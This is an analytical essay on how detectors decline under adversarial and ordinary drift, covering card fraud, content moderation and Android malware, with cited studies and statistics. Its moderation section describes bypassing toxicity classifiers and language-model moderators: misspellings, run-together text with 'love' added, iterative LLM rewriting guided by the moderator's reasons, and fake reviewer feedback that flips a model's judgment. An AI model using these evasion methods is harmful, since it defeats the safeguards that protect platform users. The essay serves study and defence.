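
A strong defence often moves fraud somewhere else, which criminologists call displacement. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit. Chips are much harder to copy, and UK Finance credits them with the decline in British counterfeit losses since 2008. The remaining counterfeiters mostly use their copies in countries that haven't yet adopted chip cards. Ordinary drift would be unlikely to match the spread of chip readers in this way.

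A chip doesn't protect purchases on a website, where a thief only has to type in the card details. Remote purchases accounted for 70% of British card fraud in 2016, and their share has hardly changed since. Across the European Economic Area, they made up 28% of card spending in 2024 but about 83% of card fraud.

| UK losses, £ million | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
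| Remote card purchases | 432.3 | 452.6 | 412.5 | 423.5 |
| Payments that victims authorised | not comparable | 420.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

Banks responded to online fraud with strong authentication. In 2024, card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher for payments to payees outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require strong authentication, than for domestic payments. Other differences between foreign and domestic shopping may explain some of that gap. In Britain, thieves now talk customers into revealing their one-time passcodes. The average loss per case of remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled, so thieves took nearly as much money in 2025 as in 2016.

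Other criminals persuade the customer to make the payment. A fraud detector looks for payments that don't seem to come from the account holder, but the account holder does make these payments, often on their usual phone and with the correct passcode. If an investigator calls, the customer may well confirm that the payment is genuine. Investment scams often start with small payments, so the payee looks familiar by the time the victim sends large sums.

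Deception of the payer accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the European data for 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total credit-transfer fraud rose 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion. Those figures imply that fraud by deception grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly. The EBA (2025) concluded in a press release that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that deception will need new measures.

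The shift continued in Britain in the first half of 2026. Losses from authorised payments rose 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million, while losses from unauthorised payments fell 2%, to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Fraudsters have also switched from one kind of deception to another. British banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. This helps when a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor and sends new account details, but not when the customer means to pay an investment firm that turns out to be fake. Scams that redirect a payment meant for a genuine payee made up over half of losses from customer-authorised payments in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from scams with a dishonest payee rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

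Displacement cannot explain all of that increase. Dishonest-payee losses rose by about £113 million in 2025, while redirection losses fell by only about £21 million. Criminals who switch may find the new method more profitable, but some of the money was lost earlier than the figures suggest. Label delay affects the national statistics as well as the models, because UK Finance records a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, and victims of romance and investment scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened.

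Fraudsters may already be moving again, this time to card payments. Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* describes criminals persuading victims to approve card payments, now that banks have better controls on transfers. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, compares fraud to a balloon that expands elsewhere when squeezed. That comparison is too pessimistic about cards, because British card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, so some of the fraud that banks prevented did not reappear on another card.

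### Fake faces and documents at the identity check

Criminals also need accounts, either to borrow in someone else's name or to receive stolen money. In a remote identity check, the applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. Software checks whether the document is genuine, the faces match and a live person is in front of the camera. An attacker can generate a document or a face with AI, or feed a prepared video into the software in place of the live camera feed, a method known as selfie injection. The EU AI Act exempts identity verification and fraud detection from some of its high-risk categories.

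The ID.me cases from 2020 show that people try this in large numbers, but there is little public evidence of how often they now succeed. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals use deepfakes to open accounts and injected selfies to get past checks, but they give no figures. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that Britain's National Fraud Database received over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, with account takeover and identity fraud driving the increase. Neither crime requires a fake face, since a criminal can use a stolen password or somebody's real documents.

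UK Finance reports that losses on card accounts that criminals opened in someone else's name fell 17% in 2025, to £16.1 million, and the number of cases fell 13%. Identity checks may have worked well against this kind of fraud. But the figures exclude accounts that criminals opened only to move stolen money. A bank may take a long time to find out that one of these accounts is fraudulent, especially if the account holder was invented, because then there is no identity theft victim who might eventually complain.

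### Better detection and higher losses

British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, up from about 67p the year before. Total fraud losses still rose 4%, to £1.28 billion. The 70p figure excludes authorised fraud, in which customers are tricked into making the payment themselves, and which accounted for the whole increase. A detector can score very well in a bank's tests on last year's stolen cards and still be useless for spotting a customer's payment to a fake investment firm.

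Losses can also hold steady or rise when criminals keep to the type of fraud a detector covers, because they make more attempts. Banks stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025, up from 67% in 2024, yet card losses rose slightly, from £592.5 million to £594.9 million, because the total value of attempts grew by about 8%.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' measure can improve when fraud gets worse. All the classifiers they compared over time did best in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and poorly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. More fraud makes it easier to fill a list of 100 cards with fraudulent ones. If a bank's list includes 30 fraudulent cards on a day with 100 in all, and 50 on a day with 300, its precision rises from 30% to 50%, but the number of fraudulent cards it misses rises from 70 to 250.

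Some of the rise in losses reflects growth in payments. European fraud rose 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, but remained at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The EBA and ECB warn against drawing strong conclusions from three years of data. National figures since then are mixed. Irish losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). Austria's central bank, OeNB (2026), counted €50.8 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the first half of 2025 but well below the €70 million in the second half of that year.

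Displacement can also make each successful fraud more harmful. The average British loss in 2025 was about £184 per unauthorised case and £2,320 per authorised case. European customers bore 38% of losses from card fraud in 2024, but about 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud. A bank that judges its card detector only by card losses would count a criminal's move from stolen cards to investment scams as a success, even though the next victim may lose far more and recover a smaller share.

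## Content moderation: evasion in public, under rules that must be published

Content moderation, which means finding and restricting posts that break the law or a platform's rules, gives adversaries more information than fraud detection does. A thief with a stolen card has to guess a bank's rules from which payments succeed, but social networks publish their rules, and users can check whether their posts are still up. If a platform removes a post, EU law usually entitles the poster to know why. Many of the people who receive these explanations are not adversaries, however, and some have done nothing wrong.

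### Matching known files and classifying new material

Matching software converts each uploaded image or video into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that moderators have already banned. Platforms choose hashes that change little under small edits, so a slightly smaller or blurrier copy still matches. An uploader can defeat matching by editing the file until its hash differs too much from the banned file's. The platform can then accept looser matches, at the risk of blocking innocent files that look similar.

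Matching cannot find material that moderators haven't seen before, so platforms use classifiers for it. An uploader can defeat a classifier by changing the features it relies on while keeping the meaning clear to people. A classifier can also miss undisguised material if its training data contained too few examples of that kind.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's classifiers did not flag the video. Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, explained that a classifier needs many thousands of examples, and such events are rare. A more sensitive classifier might have flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, and reviewers could have missed real attacks among them. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and nobody reported it until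 12 minutes after it ended. At the time, Facebook gave priority to reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide, and this report did not. Nothing in Rosen's account suggests that this first failure happened because the gunman disguised the broadcast.

Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, and hashed it to block further copies. A user of the forum 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload. It removed the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared. Roughly one in five of the copies Facebook found had therefore got past the check at upload, and the total excludes any it never found.

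Rosen attributes the misses to the variety of copies. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some came from a "core community of bad actors" who kept uploading new edits designed to defeat detection. Others came from people who filmed a television or recorded their screen, which altered the video even though they weren't trying to evade detection. Websites also re-cut the video to attract visitors.

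Facebook did not publish how many versions came from each group, so the figures don't show how much of the failure was adversarial. A comparison with ISIS propaganda suggests that accidental changes mattered a lot. Rosen writes that matching had worked very well against official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, which committed supporters spread but news channels don't rebroadcast and the wider public rarely shares. If deliberate evasion had been the main difficulty, matching should have struggled with ISIS videos too.

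Facebook responded by matching soundtracks, which often stayed the same when the picture had changed beyond recognition. It also added the versions it had found to a database shared with other companies, so once one platform catches an edit, the others may catch it too. Both measures helped against deliberate and accidental changes, but a person who filmed a television, unlike someone trying to evade detection, has no reason to alter the soundtrack once Facebook starts checking it.

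### Misspelled insults and the word "love"

Text is easier to alter than video, and small changes were enough to evade Perspective, a toxicity classifier. Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched it in February 2017 to help publishers find rude or disrespectful comments. That month Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting comments from the project's own demonstration page and misspelled the offensive words or put dots or spaces inside them. Adding a letter to "idiot" lowered one comment's score from 84% to 20%. They had no access to the model beyond the scores that the page showed to everyone. A change that worked on a word in one comment usually worked on the same word in another, so an attacker could compile a reusable dictionary of altered words.

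A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues retested the same altered comments in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). Perspective now gave most of them high scores, which suggests that its developers had updated it. The researchers then deleted the spaces between words and added the word "love". All nine comments scored below 0.40, the limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic".

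| Version of the nine comments | Average score, 2017 | Average score, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Altered spelling | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| No spaces, "love" added | not tested | 0.34 |

Nine comments are a very small sample, but the update had clearly weakened one bypass without preventing the next.

Gröndahl and colleagues also used the "love" trick on seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the hate speech and flags little else. Five of the classifiers process whole words, and their scores fell to 0.01 or lower because they treat a sentence without spaces as one unknown word. The other two process short sequences of letters, and their scores fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

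Retraining on altered examples helped against some tricks. One word-based classifier's score fell from 0.70 to 0.19 when numbers replaced letters, and recovered to 0.71 after retraining. But retraining barely helped word-based classifiers when the spaces were removed, because they treat each run-together sentence as a new word. The damage depended on which model the defender had chosen, as it did with Lowd and Meek's spam filters, and so did the value of retraining.

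Another of their experiments shows that a classifier's score can fall sharply without adversaries. They tested the classifiers on undisguised comments from other collections. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on Wikipedia and between 0.24 and 0.50 on three collections from Twitter. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiment, by contrast, a change of subject had reduced performance only slightly. Some of the drop on Twitter occurred because different people had labelled the collections by different standards of what counts as hate. Still, an owner who saw only the falling score could not have told whether anyone was attacking.

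### Language models as moderators

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and platforms increasingly use large language models for moderation. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 5,002 posts collected from Chinese platforms. The posts ranged from gambling advertisements to abuse, and all had escaped moderation until users reported them. The models missed 38.4% of the posts as written. They would presumably miss far fewer ordinary harmful posts, because every post in this collection had already got past one moderation system.

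Another language model then rewrote the posts, using the moderator's decision and the reason for it to revise its approach after each attempt. After 12 rounds, 80.3% of the posts got past the moderators with their harmful meaning still recognisable, as judged by the model that had rewritten them. Most of the increase in this rate came in the early rounds.

How well this worked depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. Jian and colleagues kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator and changed the attacker:

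| Attacker's model | Posts that got past the moderator |
| --- | --- |
| None, posts as written | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

GPT-5.5 did worst because it refused most of the requests, toned the posts down or replied with warnings. The moderator and the harm in the original posts were the same in every row, so neither explains the difference between 39.9% and 73.0%. An assessor needs to know what tools adversaries have. A real adversary would try several models and keep the best one, which makes 73.0% the more relevant figure.

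A rewrite that worked on one moderator often worked on another. Jian and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini on rewrites they had developed against one of the other two models. About half got through, compared with roughly three-quarters against the original target. A platform is therefore still exposed to bypasses developed on other platforms, even if it uses a different model.

The attacker in the test never lost an account or had to wait between attempts, though both would help a real platform defend itself. The test also contained no harmless posts, so a moderator that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

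Readers also limit how far an evader can go, since a disguise that nobody understands is useless. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) studied this limit in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, using twenty false statements about COVID-19, each disguised in seven ways and at five strengths. Replacing about three words with code words hid half of the statements from GPT-4o-mini, but after a single replacement, the same model could work out the original word only 40% of the time. Misspelled words were much easier to reconstruct, and the model still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the heaviest level of misspelling.

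Fillies and colleagues used language models as stand-ins for readers, so their results give little direct evidence about people, and a community that shares a code can read much more heavily disguised text. Jian and colleagues used human annotators, who still recognised the harmful meaning in 356 of 438 sampled rewrites that had passed moderation. The need to stay understandable therefore seems to leave evaders plenty of room to disguise what they write.

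### Facebook's cycle of attack and response

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook organised its defences against phishing, fake accounts and spam. In March 2011 the system checked 25 billion actions a day. The paper divides the contest with an attacker into four phases. In the attack phase, Facebook has not yet noticed the attack. In the detect phase, Facebook knows about the attack but is still preparing a response, for example by training a model. The defence phase begins when the response takes effect and lasts until the attacker notices that the attack has stopped working. In the mutation phase, the attacker looks for a way around the response, and then a new attack begins.

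Facebook tried to shorten its response time, which spans the attack and detect phases, and to lengthen the time-to-bypass, which spans the defence and mutation phases, so that attacks would cost more and earn less.

In one phishing attack, criminals sent links from a few hijacked accounts. Some recipients gave away their passwords, and the criminals used those recipients' accounts to send more links, so the attack grew exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour, blocked the messages and started returning the accounts to their owners. Because attacks can grow this fast, Stein and colleagues would accept a less accurate classifier if it were ready sooner. They prefer a false-positive rate of 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

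To make its defenses take longer to bypass, Facebook, like spam filter developers, relied on signs that are hard for attackers to change, such as internet addresses. It also hid its responses. A suspected phishing account could still see its own messages, but the intended victims could not. An attacker who used a test account to check whether the messages were visible would conclude that the attack was working.

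Some chain letters grew to between 1% and 5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes, and their wording changed as people passed them on. Yet Stein and colleagues found that simple methods for spotting similar text worked well against them, mainly because chain letters are not adversarial in the way that phishing is. They give no error rates for chain letters or phishing. Still, adversarial drift seems to differ from ordinary drift in more than speed, because otherwise chain letters should have been among the hardest things for Facebook to catch.

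### Ordinary users who look like evaders

Stein and colleagues also describe real users who cause trouble without meaning to, for example by sending friend requests to many strangers. Facebook deleted fake accounts, but it taught these users how to use the site properly, which it found substantially reduced unwanted requests. Explaining a rule can therefore be a good defence when someone has misunderstood it, but the same explanation would only teach a phisher what to change.

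Filters also flag people who have broken no rule. Hosseini and colleagues found that Perspective gave "It's not stupid and wrong" a toxicity score of 83%. Gröndahl and colleagues raised the score of "I love you" from 0.02 to 0.77 by adding a swear word. Comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender also caused false positives. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), a study of harm in social media research, attributes these to the training data, where most comments with such words had correctly been labeled toxic, so the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

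Someone whose harmless post is removed may reword it and try again. This can look just like evasion in the platform's records, but the person is not an adversary, because they want the system to decide correctly. Someone who disguises a forbidden word because they think the rule is unfair is an adversary, but usually has one account and makes few attempts. A platform that measured adversarial pressure by counting reworded posts would confuse both with an organised group, and would overestimate the pressure most where false positives were most common. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose posts repeatedly fail moderation, which would punish all three alike. Fake accounts, hijacked accounts and coordinated uploads are better evidence of organised evasion than the wording of a post.

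Some adversaries seek false positives so that the platform will silence somebody else. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) describes how fake feedback attributed to a human reviewer can make a language model reverse a correct judgment, either clearing hate speech or condemning a harmless post. Facebook had faced a simpler version by 2011, when attackers tried to manipulate user reports. It limited how many reports each person could make and gave more weight to reporters with a good record. Victims of such attacks especially need an explanation and a way to appeal.

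### What the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) generally requires a service that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account to tell the user which law or rule it applied and why the post breaks it. The service must also describe the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to challenge the outcome. Platforms other than small businesses must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and qualified staff must supervise the rulings on those complaints.

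Article 17 does not require a platform to reveal a classifier's score, its threshold or the features it relies on. An evader who learns that software removed a post under the hate speech rule gets much less information than Hosseini and colleagues got from Perspective's numerical score. Jian and colleagues' attacker received a reason after every attempt, but they did not test how well the attacker would have done with only the decision. Evaders can also see when a post is gone without being told.

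The duty to give reasons interferes more with concealment. It covers "shadow banning", in which a platform hides someone's posts without telling them. Facebook tricked suspected phishers by letting them see messages that nobody else could see. This would fail if Facebook also had to send them a notice.

Article 17(2) therefore exempts platforms from giving a statement of reasons to senders of "deceptive high-volume commercial content", though the senders can still go to court. The Act's preamble describes this as content that people spread by intentionally manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts.

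This exception depends on how and why people spread content, not on how severe the harm is. Someone who advertises pills through a thousand fake accounts loses the right to be told why their posts were removed. The people who kept re-editing the Christchurch video would normally keep that right because they were not selling anything, although their uploads were far more harmful. Limiting the exception to commercial content protects political speech from unexplained removal, but it also gives organised evaders without a commercial motive the same information as everyone else. And because the platform decides who is deceptive before it withholds its reasons, a small business that it mistakes for a spammer may never learn why its posts were removed.

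The Act deals with part of the conflict by requiring platforms to disclose more to regulators and approved researchers than to the public, so that outsiders can examine a moderation system without every evader learning how it works. Regulators can ask very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to explain how their algorithms work and how they test them. Approved researchers can obtain data to study certain risks. Under Article 40(5), a platform may object that access would create significant security vulnerabilities, but it must then propose another way to provide the data, and a regulator decides.

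Article 34 comes closest to treating adversarial pressure as a separate question. At least once a year, very large platforms must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content, taking into account their "severity and probability". Article 34(2) also requires them to analyse whether and how intentional manipulation, including through fake accounts and automation, influences those risks, so describing only how harmful the content would be is not enough. But the article treats manipulation as one influence on each risk, and does not require platforms to rate it separately or to report adversaries' skill, access or number of attempts. A platform could complete the analysis every year without measuring its time-to-bypass or its response time.

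## Malware detection, and how its decline differs from ordinary drift

Malware researchers have measured the decline of their models more carefully than anyone in fraud detection or moderation, because they have dated samples. AndroZoo, a public archive at the University of Luxembourg, holds millions of Android apps, both harmless and malicious. A researcher can train a detector on one year's apps and measure, month by month, how well it does on later ones.

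### Why shuffled samples inflate test scores

Many researchers instead tested their detectors by cross-validation. They shuffled all the samples, divided them into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The method works well when the data doesn't change. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a detector that has seen a few members of a family will probably recognise the rest. Suppose a family of 200 apps first appears in 2016. In each round, about 180 of them are in the training data, which makes the other 20 easy to catch, whereas a detector trained in 2014 would have seen none of the family.

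Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, removed this advantage. They took 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, trained detectors on those from 2014 and tested them on each later month. They set three rules for a fair test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from the same time. Otherwise a detector can tell them apart by age, for example by whether they use a new Android function.
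- The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The third rule matters because the share of malware affects the F1 score. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malware, and *R* is recall, the share of malware that the detector flags. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If 10% of 1,000 apps are malware, it raises 80 correct alerts and 18 false ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If 90% are malware, it raises 720 correct alerts and 2 false ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89, although the detector is no better.

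To summarise performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the area under the curve of monthly scores. If *f*ₖ is the score in month *k* and there are *N* months, then:

- AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.6.

With 10% malware throughout, the F1 score of DREBIN, a detector that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, fell from 0.91 on shuffled samples to 0.58 on samples newer than its training data. MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call each other, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Its published scores had reached 0.99, in a test with 86% malware. A buyer who relied on the published scores would have picked MaMaDroid, the worst of the three detectors in the realistic test. The best was a deep-learning detector, with an AUT (area under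 time) of 0.64.

### Replications with newer apps

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to 259,230 apps and to the end of 2018, in a longer paper also called *TESSERACT*. DREBIN's average F1 was 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the next two. The decline was less even from quarter to quarter. F1 stayed at 0.74 or 0.75 for nine months, dropped to 0.62 and then 0.50 in the next two quarters, and recovered slightly before falling again.

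Two larger studies cover 2013 to 2025, except 2015. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used just over a million apps, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used 858,859. Both found steep declines. In *LAMDA*, LightGBM, a standard model built from decision trees, had an F1 of 97% on apps from its training years, 59% on apps from 2016–2017 and 47% on apps from 2018–2025. In *McNdroid*, some detectors did better on the later period than on the earlier one, so a wider gap in time doesn't always mean a worse score. The studies are not fully independent, because their research teams overlap and both used AndroZoo.

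Smaller studies also found that detectors do worse on newer apps. *Moirae* (2026) reports that one older detector's accuracy fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) also found lower scores as the time gap grew, but warns that the proportions of harmless and malicious apps changed at the same time.

The size of the decline is much less certain. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two datasets that cover the same years and follow all three rules. They trained DREBIN on each year and tested it on the next. Its average AUT was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.72 on the other. The dataset with the higher score took nearly all its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from a separate malware collection, so a detector could do well partly by learning where an app came from.

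### Forecasting models that nobody attacks

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how models age when nobody is trying to defeat them. They used 32 datasets to predict the weather in Basel, waiting times at a hospital's outpatient facilities, flight delays at US airports and individual share prices. For each dataset they trained four types of model on a year of data, starting from many randomly chosen dates, and compared the error on later data with the error at the time of training. They chose only datasets without abrupt changes, and models that were initially accurate.

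Performance declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Errors grew slowly in some models, rose and fell with the seasons in others, and hardly changed for several years in others. Some models failed suddenly, including a neural network that worked well for about a year before its errors shot up. A simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate.

These results show that two apparent signs of an adversary also occur without one. The neural network's errors jumped suddenly on a forecasting task, so ordinary drift isn't always gradual. Two detectors trained on the same malware aged differently, but this is weak evidence of an adversary because the weather and hospital models did so too. Speed of decline doesn't separate the malware detectors from the other models either. DREBIN's nine good months are fewer than the neural network's twelve, but the difference is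 small compared with the range among the forecasting models.

Ordinary change can also reduce a detector's performance as much as years of malware development. Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on Google Play apps and tested it on apps from other stores, with no deliberate gap in time. Its F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.78 on other Google Play apps. Nobody had designed the apps in the other stores to exploit this detector.

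### Which errors increase

Haque and colleagues' results provide a partial check on the Elastic engineer's report that false positives stay low while false negatives jump, because they measured both kinds of error for four types of model trained on apps from 2013 and 2014:

| Test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2014 | 1.7–4.8% | 2.6–4.1% |
| 2016–2017 | 51–56% | 1.9–4.7% |
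| 2018–2025 | 64–70% | 1.1–1.7% |

In the last period, every model missed most malware but flagged fewer harmless apps than it had in the first. Anyone who tracked only false positives would have thought the detectors were improving.

Kan and colleagues' results are less consistent with the engineer's report. DREBIN raised 596 false alarms in the first two years and 2,605 in the next two. The later period had more apps, but the share of harmless apps that DREBIN flagged also rose, from about 0.9% to 2.2%. A company that retrains every month would never keep a model long enough to see this rise, so the engineer's report may well hold for working products.

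The engineer's explanation was that harmless software changes less than malware. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) also describes malware as changing faster, because malware writers modify their code to avoid detection. But when Kamol and colleagues compared each year's Android apps with those of 2013, they found that the harmless apps had changed more, especially in how their functions call each other. They attribute this to new Android functions and programming practices.

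A likelier explanation for the low false-positive rate is that a detector learns the signs of the malware in its training data. A new app usually lacks those signs, whether it is a harmless game or a new kind of malware, so the detector classifies it as harmless. If so, false negatives would rise even if malware authors were not trying to evade detection. A criminal who switches from sending premium-rate text messages to stealing bank passwords may write quite different code just because the new crime requires it.

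The owner's choices also affect the balance between missed malware and false alarms. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in DREBIN's training data from 10% to 55%, the number of malicious apps it missed over four years fell from 13,251 to 10,409, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. Companies that sell malware detectors cannot accept that many false alarms, so they tend to choose settings that let more new malware through.

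Vela and colleagues' study cannot show whether ordinary drift produces the same pattern, because its models predict quantities, such as a temperature or a waiting time. Errors in these predictions are measured by size, not classified as false positives or false negatives.

### How well retraining works

Kan and colleagues also retrained the detectors every month on all the apps seen so far. This raised DREBIN's AUT over four years from 0.50 to 0.79, and a deep-learning detector's from 0.49 to 0.82. Retraining recovered most of the loss, since the two detectors had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 on shuffled samples. The benefit also lasted, as the retrained DREBIN's AUT was 0.81 over the first two years and 0.79 over all four.

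Retraining on every app required 201,490 correct labels, nearly 140 a day. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand. Labelling only the 1% of apps that DREBIN classified with the least confidence gave an AUT of 0.63, but even that may be too much work at the scale of an app store. *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day, so labelling 1% would mean 100 a day, still above the estimate of 80.

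Retraining on a small number of labelled apps slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that chooses 400 apps a month for labelling and retrains on them. Its F1 was 96% on apps from 2014, 87% on those from 2016–2017 and 71% on those from 2018–2025. Another method's F1 fell from 92% to 21%.

Forecasters can get labels more easily, since they can measure the temperature on the day they predicted. In Vela and colleagues' tests, newly trained models generally performed well whatever the starting date, which suggests that retraining works in forecasting too. Retraining therefore helps against both kinds of drift, and the practical difference in these studies is how much effort it takes to get correct labels.

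### What archived malware cannot show

None of these experiments could test whether malware authors react to a particular detector. The people who wrote the malware in AndroZoo never saw the copy of DREBIN that Kan and colleagues trained years later. Many were presumably trying to evade the antivirus products of their own time, and some of their tricks also worked on DREBIN. Monthly retraining may have kept working for four years because nobody was trying to evade each new version.

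Other evidence shows that such searches can succeed. Researchers reverse-engineered a commercial antivirus engine and found character sequences that it strongly associated with harmless files (Hoffman 2021, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*). Attaching them to a malicious file was enough to get it accepted. Criminals also adapt to analysis methods. Haque and colleagues cite SoumniBot, an Android trojan that obscures the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Neither example shows how much of the measured decline comes from evasion.

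The labels in the archives also miss the most successful evasion. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Malware that evaded every engine was therefore labeled harmless, and correctly flagging it would have counted as a false positive. The study excluded apps flagged by one to three engines, about 13% of the archive, which probably included some malware that had evaded most engines.

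Apps' creation dates can also be unreliable. Chow and colleagues point out that attackers can alter the date stored inside an app, and that Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware keeps circulating for years, so even an accurate date may be a poor guide to when a detector would have encountered the app.

Researchers disagree about what to call the changes they measure. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) attributes drift in malware to its developers' desire to make money and avoid detection, whereas *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that tests detectors against the "natural evolution" of harmless and malicious apps. Both descriptions may be partly right, because the motives listed in *Transcending Transcend* also include finding new kinds of abuse, which changes malware without necessarily helping it evade detection.

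Windows malware provides some evidence that the platform affects how quickly detectors decline. People who write Windows malware have plenty of reason to evade detection, yet Kan and colleagues found much less drift in Windows programs than in Android apps, which they attribute to Windows changing more slowly. If evasion alone caused the decline on Android, Windows detectors should have declined about as fast. The comparison is rough because the Windows dataset counted a file as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged it, and such files are probably easy to recognise. The Windows detector suddenly got worse at the start of 2018, but the people who compiled the dataset had deliberately chosen harder malware for that year.

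An antivirus company could distinguish ordinary drift from malware authors' adaptation by training two different detectors on the same data, releasing one, and privately running the other on the same incoming files. New Android versions and new kinds of crime would affect both. If the released detector started missing much more malware than the private one, and the gap closed each time the company replaced the released detector and then opened again, malware authors would almost certainly be reacting to it. The company would also learn how long malware authors take to bypass a released detector, which can't be measured from an archive of old apps.

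## What the cases share: how a rare error becomes a routine one

Searching for a bypass is often worthwhile for malware authors, spammers, card thieves and people who re-edit banned videos.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a classifier lets through one harmful item in 100,000, so that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.00001. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the probability that at least one succeeds is:

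- *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An adversary needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If each costs *c*, the expected cost of the search is *c*/*p*. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, that is $0.001 / 0.00001, or $100. An unlucky adversary will pay more:

| Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $10 | 10% |
| 100,000 | $100 | 63% |
| 300,000 | $300 | 95% |
| 500,000 | $500 | 99% |

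The first row also applies to the developer, who has about a nine in ten chance of finding no error when testing the classifier on 10,000 harmful items. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with language models. Developers typically test these models on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing them to answer billions a day.

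Finding one error does little damage unless the adversary can repeat it. Suppose a system receives a million ordinary inputs a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong, which is about 50 errors over five days. An adversary with a bypass that works 90% of the time, who uses it 20,000 times a day, causes 90,000 errors in the same period. The adversary sends only about 2% of all inputs but raises the system's overall error rate from 0.001% to about 1.8%.

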